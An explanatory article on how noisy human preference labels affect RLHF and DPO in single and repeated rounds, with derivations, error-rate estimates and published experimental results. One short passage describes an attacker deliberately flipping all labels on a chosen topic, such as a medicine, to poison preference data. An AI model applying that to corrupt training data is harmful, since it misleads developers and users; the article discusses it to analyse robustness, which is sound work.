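# Noisy Human Feedback in Single-Round and Repeated Preference Training

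## Preference training in one round and in repeated rounds

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus, and usually also to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). In preference training, someone compares two responses to the same prompt and records which is better, and training then makes responses like the better one more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. Comparisons are popular partly because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), they are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

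Human preference labels are noisy. Annotators misread, hurry and disagree, so some of their labels favor the worse response. In a single round of training, these errors affect the model once. But many developers run several rounds, in which the model that learned from the wrong labels writes the responses for the next round and may also label them. Some errors average out over the rounds and others grow, depending on how a single round works.

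### From one comparison to a reward

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" One response recommends ten minutes followed by cold water, and the other recommends four minutes and includes a confident paragraph on protein chemistry. An annotator picks the ten-minute answer. The prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose") form one preference pair. The policy is the language model, viewed as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses.

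Turning such choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden reward $r^*$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

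Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the ten-minute answer scores one point higher, people pick it 73% of the time. With a three-point lead they pick it 95% of the time, and with a tie, 50%. These probabilities depend only on the difference in scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Under this model, some labels favour the lower-scoring response (27% of them at a gap of one point) even if annotators make no mistakes. Whether those labels count as wrong depends on how an error is defined.

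Nobody observes $r^*$, so developers estimate it. They take a language model, swap its final word-predicting layer for one that outputs a single number, and fit the result to the labels by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. This is the reward model. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Close pairs are hard, as one would expect. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons and had annotators grade how much better the preferred response was. On its own test set the helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they had graded "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those they had graded "negligibly better" or "unsure".

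### Maximising the reward without drifting too far

The next step is to find a policy whose responses score highly. Pure maximisation is risky, because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts:

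$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree exactly, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers. Developers often optimise this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps.

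The objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

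So the new policy is the reference, reweighted by an exponential. If the reference finds the two egg answers equally probable and their rewards differ by one point, the better answer becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as probable at $\beta = 0.1$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan note in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) that a $\beta$ near zero puts all probability on the top-scoring response, while a very large $\beta$ leaves the reference unchanged. The exponential applies to mistakes in the reward too. At $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by a tenth of a point makes its probability relative to other responses 2.7 times what it should be.

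### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Let $s_\pi$ be the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one under the policy in training, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their two probabilities, and let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be the same log-odds under the reference. Putting this policy in the place of $\pi^*$ leaves

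$$m = \beta\,\big(s_\pi - s_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The margin $m$ is how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference does, scaled by $\beta$.

The margin is measured relative to the reference, so it can be positive even when the policy still gives the bad answer a higher probability. Suppose the bad four-minute answer is ten times as probable as the ten-minute one under the reference, and training reduces that to five times. The margin is now positive, although the four-minute answer is still more probable. When training starts from the reference, every margin is zero, and replacing the reference with the current policy sets every margin back to zero.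 $\beta$ determines how far the policy has to move to reach a given margin. A margin of 2 requires the odds between the two responses to shift by a factor of about 7 at $\beta = 1$, and by $e^{20}$ at $\beta = 0.1$, so a small $\beta$ allows much larger departures from the reference.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when the margin reaches 2, and 0.88 at a margin of −2. Pairs that the policy orders against their label therefore get the largest weights, including pairs that the policy already orders correctly but whose labels are reversed.

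### The repeated loop

A single round uses responses from the model as it was before training. Repeating the process goes like this:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A labeller compares them and marks the better one.
3. Training on the labelled pairs produces a new policy, either through DPO or through a reward model.
4. The developer chooses the reference model and the starting weights for the next round.
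5. The new policy replaces the old one in step 1, and the cycle begins again.

One pass through these steps is a round, and the whole procedure is called iterative preference optimisation (also "iterated RLHF", "online RLHF" or "iterative DPO"). The details vary. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes a version of iterative DPO in which the policy writes several responses per prompt, only the best and the worst become a pair, and each round typically has its own share of the prompts. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes other options. Step 3 can use only the newest pairs, all pairs so far, or a sample of constant size. The next round can start from the latest policy, the original fine-tuned model, or a blend.

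Developers repeat preference training mainly because labelled data become outdated as the policy changes. The first reward model learns from the first policy's responses, which are mostly mediocre. Optimisation then produces responses that score higher than anything in the training data. For these responses, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues explain in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the reward model's scores can diverge from human preferences. For *Llama 2*, Meta gathered human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions. Before each new round of tuning, it collected comparisons of the latest model's responses.

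Meta's later work on chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger puts numbers on the staleness. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, took a model through 15 versions and tested reward models from different dates on batches of human comparisons from late 2024. Each row is a reward model that had seen all data up to the date on the left, and the entries give its accuracy:

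| Data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On comparisons from live conversations between annotators and the model, the September reward model's accuracy fell within a month from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%, close to chance. Users' conversations and the product were also changing over those months, so the policy's drift may not explain the whole drop. The same team ran a more direct test, training one checkpoint on conversations with the latest model and a copy on conversations with earlier versions. The first scored 10.6% higher on the company's measure of how deeply users engage, which is not the same as quality.

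*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, provides similar evidence. DPO on another model's responses improved the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all, whereas DPO on its own responses won in 10 of 14 settings. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical argument. Learning from a fixed dataset is slow because it contains few responses like those of the best policy. With repeated rounds, a first batch improves the policy somewhat, and the improved policy writes more relevant responses, which make the next batch more informative. The proof assumes exact labels. With inexact labels, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences, so faster convergence may only mean reaching the wrong policy sooner.

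Fresh sampling also has a limit. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that the loop can only work with what the current policy produces. If the policy never gives the ten-minute answer, annotators can't prefer it.

### Where the labels come from

People can label new responses in every round, as they did for *Llama 2* and for Meta's chat characters, but this is slow and expensive. Even then, most of the policy's training signal comes from a reward model, which learns from the sample that people labeled and then scores far more responses than people could read.

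A reward model can also do all the labelling. It may stay fixed after the first round, or the developer may retrain it, which requires new labels. Wolf and colleagues retrain theirs each round on labels from a much larger reward model, used in place of people. If a fixed reward model was trained only on the original pairs, its labels on new responses add no information about human preferences, so it is unclear why more rounds should beat plain DPO on the same data.

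Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model as the true preference. They averaged win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses. Plain DPO reached 63.3%, while iterative DPO reached 41.2% after one round, 61.8% after two and 72.7% after three. They argue that a separate reward model is easier to fit than the reward implicit in a policy because it outputs a single number, and it did pick the best and worst of several responses more accurately. When they gave DPO the reward model's probabilities as soft labels on the old pairs, with no new responses, it reached 68.0%. That closes about half the gap between plain DPO and three rounds of iterative DPO, which suggests that stale data explains only part of the difference.

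The remaining possibility is self-labelling, where the model being trained judges its own responses. Usually a prompt asks it to compare or grade them. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy can also provide the labels, an idea Rafailov and colleagues raised as an open question in 2023. Self-labelling is cheap and needs no outside judge, but it adds no new evidence about what people want, so a preference the model learned by mistake can determine later labels.

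### New rounds and repeated passes

Some papers instead use "iterative" to mean repeated passes over one fixed dataset. In *RLTHF* (2025), for example, a language model labels an existing corpus, people correct comparisons it probably got wrong, a reward model learns from the result, and the cycle repeats. This improves the labels without changing the responses. Ordinary training for several epochs is also iterative in this sense.

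On-policy and off-policy data can overlap, because a new round may reuse old data. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) calls a response on-policy in the round in which the current policy generated it, and off-policy in any later round that reuses it. Reusing old samples helped Meta train Llama 2. Up to the third version, Meta trained each version only on the best samples from the one just before, and the third was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added top samples from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem.

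Wrong labels affect the two kinds of training very differently. In a fixed dataset, a wrong label stays attached to its pair. It does the same harm on every pass, but someone can still find and correct it. In repeated training, the pair may be gone by the next round, but if training on its label led the model to give confident four-minute answers, the next batch will contain more of them.

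## What counts as a wrong label, and how common wrong labels are

Suppose the ten-minute egg answer has a true reward one point higher than the four-minute answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 27% of labels will still favour the four-minute answer, and researchers differ on whether to call those labels errors. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, count a label as noisy whenever it contradicts the order of the true rewards. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, divide labelling into two stages. A person first chooses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, then distraction or deliberate tampering may reverse the recorded choice, and only this reversal counts as an error. If no choices are reversed, the error rate for the egg answers is 27% under the first definition and zero under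 the second.

Most of the theory follows the two-stage version, in which a person chooses an answer and the label is then reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate. Choice and reversal are worth separating because disagreement in the choices is useful. Some people want a short answer and others want a detailed one, and one person may go either way on a close pair. A reward model uses the resulting split of votes to estimate how much better one answer is than the other. If everyone always picked the better answer, the labels would show which answer was better but not by how much.

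### Ways for labels to go wrong

The simplest noise model is random flipping, where every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of reversal regardless of the responses. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, call the result an $\varepsilon$-mislabeled dataset. If a share $p$ of the original choices favours the better response, the share in the recorded data is

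$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 annotators prefer the ten-minute answer, and flips reverse 20% of all labels. That answer keeps 72 of its 90 votes and gains 2 of the other 10, for a total of 74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap equals the log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the share of votes for the ten-minute answer. The gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The ten-minute answer still ranks higher, but the preference for it looks about half as strong as it is.

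Im and Li also define an $\omega$-uncertain dataset, in which the chance of picking the better response is $\sigma(\text{gap}/\omega)$. Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the Bradley-Terry model, and larger values push every choice towards a coin toss. Close pairs get there first. With $\omega = 2.1$, the egg pair again drops from 90% to 74%, just as it did with random flips, but other pairs come out differently:

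| True share | Log-odds | Share with 20% flips | Log-odds | Share with $\omega = 2.1$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 2.19 |

Annotator uncertainty divides all the log-odds by the same number. Random flips cap every observed preference at 80%, so they weaken the clearest preferences the most. Telling the two apart requires looking at easy comparisons, because annotators who are merely uncertain rarely get those wrong, while random flips affect them as often as any others.

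Gao and colleagues include a variant for labels that come from a reward model. They add Gaussian noise to each response's true score and label the response with the higher total as preferred, which again produces mistakes mainly on pairs with close true scores.

A single flip rate for all pairs is implausible, and Xu and colleagues give each pair its own. They predict it by logistic regression from the length of the responses, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model), and the reward margin, on the assumption that long or convoluted text is harder to annotate. If a pair's flip rate exceeds 50%, its recorded preference is more likely to be wrong than right, even if the average flip rate over the dataset is low. However, the model uses only the average and the absolute difference of each feature, so a pair's flip rate is the same whichever response is longer. The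 model can therefore represent annotators making more mistakes on long texts, but not favouring the longer text.

Annotators also differ in how often they mislabel. If half the labels come from someone with a 5% flip rate and half from someone with a 35% rate, the pooled data look as if everyone had a 20% rate. A record of who labelled what makes it possible to estimate each annotator's reliability, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses such estimates to infer the true labels.

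Even a very small share of wrong labels can matter if someone flips them deliberately. Im and Li discuss the case where at most $N^c$ of $N$ labels are wrong, with $c$ between 0 and 1. For 10,000 labels and $c = 0.5$, the limit is 100 flips, or 1%. Flipping 100 labels at random would lower a 90% preference to 89.2%, but an attacker can choose which labels to flip. If the dataset has 100 pairs about one particular medicine, the attacker could reverse all of them.

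Nobody has to intend harm for errors to concentrate in this way. Systematic error favours the same kind of response again and again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common cases: longer answers look more helpful, and annotators prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Flattery can have a similar effect. A simple way to write this down is to add a bonus $b$ for the favoured style, positive when $y_1$ has it and negative when $y_2$ does:

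$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2) + b\big)$$

In the egg pair, the true preference for the ten-minute answer is 90%. Suppose the confident paragraph on protein chemistry raises annotators' score for the other answer by three points. This is a large effect, chosen to make the result easy to see. The log-odds in favour of the ten-minute answer fall from 2.20 to −0.80, so only 31% of labels favour it and the order of the two answers reverses.

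More labels don't fix systematic error. A majority of 25 annotators picks the better answer 99.5% of the time with 20% random flips, but about 2% of the time with the three-point bonus. Systematic error can also make data look cleaner than they are. If the better answer were the one with the chemistry, the bonus would raise its share of the votes from 90% to 99%, and annotators would rarely disagree.

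### From disagreement to an error rate

Nobody can look up the true preference, so most measurements of wrong labels start from disagreement between labellers. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the ROPO method, measured agreement on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries of Reddit posts. Human annotators relabelled 200 pairs, and two language models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max, labelled 1,000 pairs that included those 200. Agreement among the people, the models and the dataset's own labels ranged from 57% to 76%. Liang and colleagues inferred that roughly 25% to 45% of labels are noisy.

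They essentially subtracted the agreement from 100%, which works only if one of the two labellers is always right. Suppose instead that each pair has one correct answer and that both labellers miss it independently with probability $\varepsilon$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

At 76% agreement this gives an error rate of 14%, and at 57% it gives 31%. Both are well below what subtraction gives, but they assume each question has one correct answer, which is doubtful. Two careful people who choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is the same formula with $p$ in place of $1-\varepsilon$. At a one-point gap they agree 61% of the time. Agreement of 61% can therefore mean that everyone has a 27% error rate on questions with clear answers, or that nobody makes errors on questions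 that are fairly close. Two people who both fall for the chemistry paragraph agree and are both wrong, so shared bias makes the estimated error rate too low.

Simulations by Gao and colleagues give an idea of how many "wrong" labels could come from close pairs alone. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They then labeled new pairs, preferring the higher-scoring response with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}/\gamma)$, where the gap is the difference in scores, and adjusted $\gamma$ until a chosen share of labels went against the higher score. On TL;DR summaries, this took $\gamma = 0.9$ for 20% and 1.25 for 25%. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, it took 0.75 for 25% and 1.06 for 30%. The Bradley-Terry model is the case $\gamma = 1$, so even without any flipped labels it would make a little over 20% of labels wrong for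 the summaries and just under 30% for the dialogues. These figures are rough because they depend on the score scale of a model that itself learned from noisy labels.

Agreement also varies with the people and the task. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a study of reward models, cites figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students compared responses after reading a list of features that might matter for each prompt. For *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two authors independently labelled 200 pairs, each with a response from the model in training and a reference response. The last column below uses the formula that assumes independent errors and one correct answer.

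| Labellers | Agreement | 100% minus agreement | Error rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 37% | 25% |
| OpenAI labellers | 72.6% | 27.4% | 16% |
| Students, helpfulness | 70% | 30% | 18% |
| Students, harmlessness | 86% | 14% | 8% |
| Two authors, 200 pairs | 78% | 22% | 13% |

The harmlessness pairs probably had clearer answers, which is more likely than the students having become more careful. The two authors who labelled 200 pairs disagreed on 22% of them, yet their labels gave the trained model similar win rates, 70.0% and 71.5%. The labels from GPT-5-nano, the language model used as the automatic judge, differed from each author's on about a quarter of the pairs and gave a win rate of 68.5%. The disagreements largely cancelled in the average, as random errors would, but a bias shared by all three would have produced the same pattern.

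### The range of 20% to 40%

The common claim that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy comes from Gao and colleagues, who compiled ten error rates from earlier work. Only one of these, the 19% to 37% from the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues (2023), is for human annotators. The other nine are for language models or reward models used as labellers.

Human judges in the MT-Bench study disagreed with one another on 19% of comparisons when only clear votes counted, and on 37% when ties counted as a separate verdict. These are disagreement rates, not error rates. If judges make errors independently and at the same rate, 19% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 11%.

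The figures for machine labellers come largely from comparisons with human labels, so human mistakes can count as machine errors. If people are wrong on 20% of pairs and a reward model on 10%, independently, they disagree on 26%. The rates also mix easy and hard pairs. Gao and colleagues list 35.5% to 36.8% for the Llama 2 reward models, but Meta's helpfulness model differed from annotators on 19.3% of the clearest pairs and 45.3% of the closest. The 20% to 40% range is a fair description of how often labellers differ, but it has little support as a flip rate for human labels.

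### The estimate for HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset of nearly 170,000 dialogues, in which people chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two responses. Im and Li put the noise in its labels at more than 25%, citing two earlier studies. Both studies arrived at about 25%, but they measured different things.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had three members of their lab relabel 160 pairs, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The relabellers could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and the majority decided. For 25% of the pairs, they preferred the response that the original annotator had rejected. For another 25%, they found both responses bad. With so few pairs, sampling error alone gives the share of reversed labels a range of about 18% to 32%. At most three quarters of the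 pairs had a winner, and among those the original label was reversed at least a third of the time.

Some of these reversals are plain mistakes. In one dialogue, a user who has already heard about board games asks for other ideas for a date. The chosen response offers more board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. But the relabellers' judgments aren't definitive, because they used their own sense of "better" and their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

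When both responses in a pair are bad, reversing the label would not make it right. In one such pair, a user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both responses go along with the plan. The original annotators had no way to reject both, so their label is close to random.

Yeh and colleagues also looked at why their relabellers disagreed. In the pairs with low agreement, they attributed 37% of cases to different thresholds (how bad is too bad), 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions, 4% to errors in both responses and only 2% to mislabelling. This breakdown leaves out the reversed labels, so it doesn't show that mistakes are rare in HH-RLHF. It does suggest that careful people mostly disagree for reasons other than carelessness.

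*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reached its 25% without relabelling. The team trained ten reward models and averaged their scores, and in about a quarter of the pairs the rejected response had the higher average. This is weak evidence that the labels are wrong, because a perfect reward model would contradict 27% of the labels on pairs with a one-point gap even if no labels had been flipped. The models were also trained on the same kind of labels they were used to check. If annotators generally favour long answers, the reward models will tend to score long answers higher and contradict correct labels on pairs where a short answer won.

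All these estimates assume that there is a true preference to recover. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates label noise from preference ambiguity, as when one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators may not have stable preferences. Where they don't, a flip has no true preference to reverse, so $\varepsilon$ has no clear meaning. Asking the same person the same question twice could test this, but the agreement figures above all compare different labellers.

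## What wrong labels do to one round of training

When the label on the egg pair is reversed, DPO raises the probability of the confident four-minute answer and lowers that of the ten-minute answer. The size of the push depends on the margin $m$, because each pair changes the policy in proportion to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Let $u$ be the margin in favour of the truly better answer. With a correct label $m = u$, and the pair has weight $\sigma(-u)$. With a reversed label $m = -u$, and the weight is $\sigma(u)$. So the more firmly the policy favours the ten-minute answer, the harder the wrong label pulls it back. That pull can only double, from 0.5 to 1. The bigger change is in the correct labels, whose weight falls towards zero as the policy learns. If every pair has the same $u$ and 20% of labels are wrong, the weights are:

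| $u$ | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a wrong label | Wrong labels' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 40% |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 83% |

The average push towards the better answer is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-u) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(u)$, which simplifies to $1 - \varepsilon - \sigma(u)$. It starts at $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$, when $u = 0$, and reaches zero at $u = \log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, which is 1.39 when 20% of labels are flipped. Above that value of $u$, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones. Loss functions that correct for noise, such as the one by Chowdhury and colleagues, adjust these weights to the flip rate.

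*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives that if annotators also disagree among themselves, the recorded share of votes $q$ replaces $1-\varepsilon$, and the best margin is $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. For the egg pair, flipping 20% of the labels lowers the best margin from 2.20 to 1.05.

A margin of 1.05 is still large enough for the policy to strongly favor the ten-minute answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the reference model's odds of the ten-minute answer over the other by about 35,000. Without flips the factor would be 3.5 billion, but the policy would almost always give the ten-minute answer in both cases. If training reached this optimum, moderate random flipping would hardly change how the policy answers.

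### Early stopping and repeated passes

That optimum assumes many labels for each pair, but most datasets have only one. If the only label on the egg pair is wrong, the loss on that pair keeps falling however far the policy moves towards the four-minute answer. For this reason, Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) against treating one person's choice as a unanimous preference.

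Only the other pairs in the dataset counteract a wrong label. Most labels on similar questions are correct, and together they teach the policy to prefer accurate answers in general. Early in training, all weights are near 0.5, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. Once the policy has learned what the correct labels have in common, their weights are small, and much of the remaining gradient comes from wrong labels. The policy can fit those mainly by memorising individual pairs, which takes repeated passes over the data.

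Chen and colleagues show that little of this happens before overfitting. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF for five epochs and looked at training pairs where the reference model gave the rejected response the higher probability. When the validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of these pairs had switched order. They treat this as a failure of DPO because they take the labels as correct, but where a label is wrong, not switching protects the model's correct ranking.

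They also derive how far the loss on a pair must fall before the model switches which response it makes more probable. If the reference makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as probable as the chosen one, the loss must drop below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For two long responses with $c = 50$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.007. A wrong label still shifts some probability towards the worse response long before the order changes.

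Stopping early, when accuracy levels off, can also leave a developer with a worse model. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 19,852 comparisons from the public dataset UltraFeedback, after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. After one pass, accuracy on held-out pairs with unflipped labels was 64.7% without flips and 65.9% with 30% flips, so the noise did no visible damage. A second pass raised accuracy by 2.0 points without flips and lowered it by 0.6 points with 30% flips, although a drop that small could be chance. But the second pass improved the model's written responses at every flip rate. With 30% flips, their win rate against a fixed baseline rose from 26.4% to 34.5%.

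### The 30-point figure

Gao and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2024 study that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, a figure that is often quoted. They used T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from the fine-tuned model and grouped them into four pairs. The reward model from their noise simulations again determined the correct labels.

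They then made 5% to 50% of the labels wrong, using random flips, Bradley-Terry-style choices or Gaussian noise on the scores. After DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, they counted how often the new model's response scored higher than the starting model's.

The results section describes a milder effect than the abstract does. Below 30% noise, 10 more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Losses of 20 to 30 points appeared only above 40% noise, where labels are nearly random. The trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but less than half the time at 50%. Most of the error rates estimated for human labels lie in the range where the win rate falls fairly slowly as noise increases.

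The curve should steepen because the useful signal in a label is proportional to $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Going from 10% to 20% flips lowers the signal from 0.8 to 0.6, while going from 40% to 50% lowers it from 0.2 to 0, leaving none. To estimate a preference as well as with no flips, a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%.

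At the same noise rate, all three kinds of noise did about the same damage. A larger $\beta$ generally didn't help, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made results worse. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the outcome, which probably makes the results at low noise look better than they are.

Later experiments with random flips have found drops smaller than 30 points. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports win rates on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares responses on a planning task, Plasma Plan, with those of Google's PaLM 2-L. The table shows their DPO results alongside Luo and colleagues' results after two passes. The win rates are measured against different opponents, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

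| Measure | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, win rate | 58.7 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 42.1 |
| Plasma Plan, win rate | – | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| UltraFeedback, accuracy on held-out pairs | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 |

The largest drop for a 10-point increase in flipped labels is 8.6 points, on GSM8K. Performance on Plasma Plan falls by only 3.5 points when flipped labels rise from 10% to 30%. On UltraFeedback, accuracy barely changes while the win rate falls by 15.5 points.

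### A theorem about tolerance

Im and Li prove that under some conditions even a high flip rate does almost no harm. They represent each prompt by the model's last hidden state (the vector from which it predicts the next word), scaled to length one, so prompts are points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. There are two kinds of prompt and two possible single-token responses, one correct for each kind.

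Each kind forms a cluster around a central direction $\mu$. Within a cluster, the density is proportional to $e^{\kappa \mu^\top x}$, which is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere. The parameter $\gamma = 2\kappa/d$ measures how tight the clusters are. Half of the $N$ training prompts come from each cluster, and random flips reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. Training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value.

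The risk is the share of new prompts for which the margin has the wrong sign. If the clusters are far enough apart and

$$\varepsilon \le \tfrac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

then with high probability the risk is at most $c\,\exp\!\big(-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))\big)$ for some constant $c$. In a model like Llama-3.1-8B, with $d = 4096$, this is practically zero for $\gamma = 1$. As $N$ grows, the tolerable flip rate approaches 50%.

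The proof uses the fact that all pairs have equal weight at the start of training, so the first update moves the final layer along the difference between the average of the prompts labelled as the first kind and the average of those labelled as the second. Random flips mix some of each cluster into the other average, which multiplies the expected difference by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ but leaves its direction unchanged. In a finite sample, chance variation shifts the direction by an amount that shrinks as $N$ grows. As long as the remaining difference is large compared with this variation, the boundary between the two predictions runs between the clusters. It stays there if training is short, because the pairs' weights remain nearly equal.

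The same argument applies to IPO and SLiC, two relatives of DPO. IPO replaces the logistic loss with $(m - \tfrac12)^2$, and SLiC replaces it with $\max(0, 1-m)$. Both losses also weight all pairs equally when the margins are zero.

The theorem gives no usable threshold for a real dataset. Its formal version requires the cluster centres to be at least 157 degrees apart, or nearly opposite, and limits the angle according to the number of examples. Both conditions can hold only with more than about 26 billion examples. The theorem is more useful for the shape of the curve it predicts, which stays flat for a long stretch when the data is well separated and declines earlier when it isn't.

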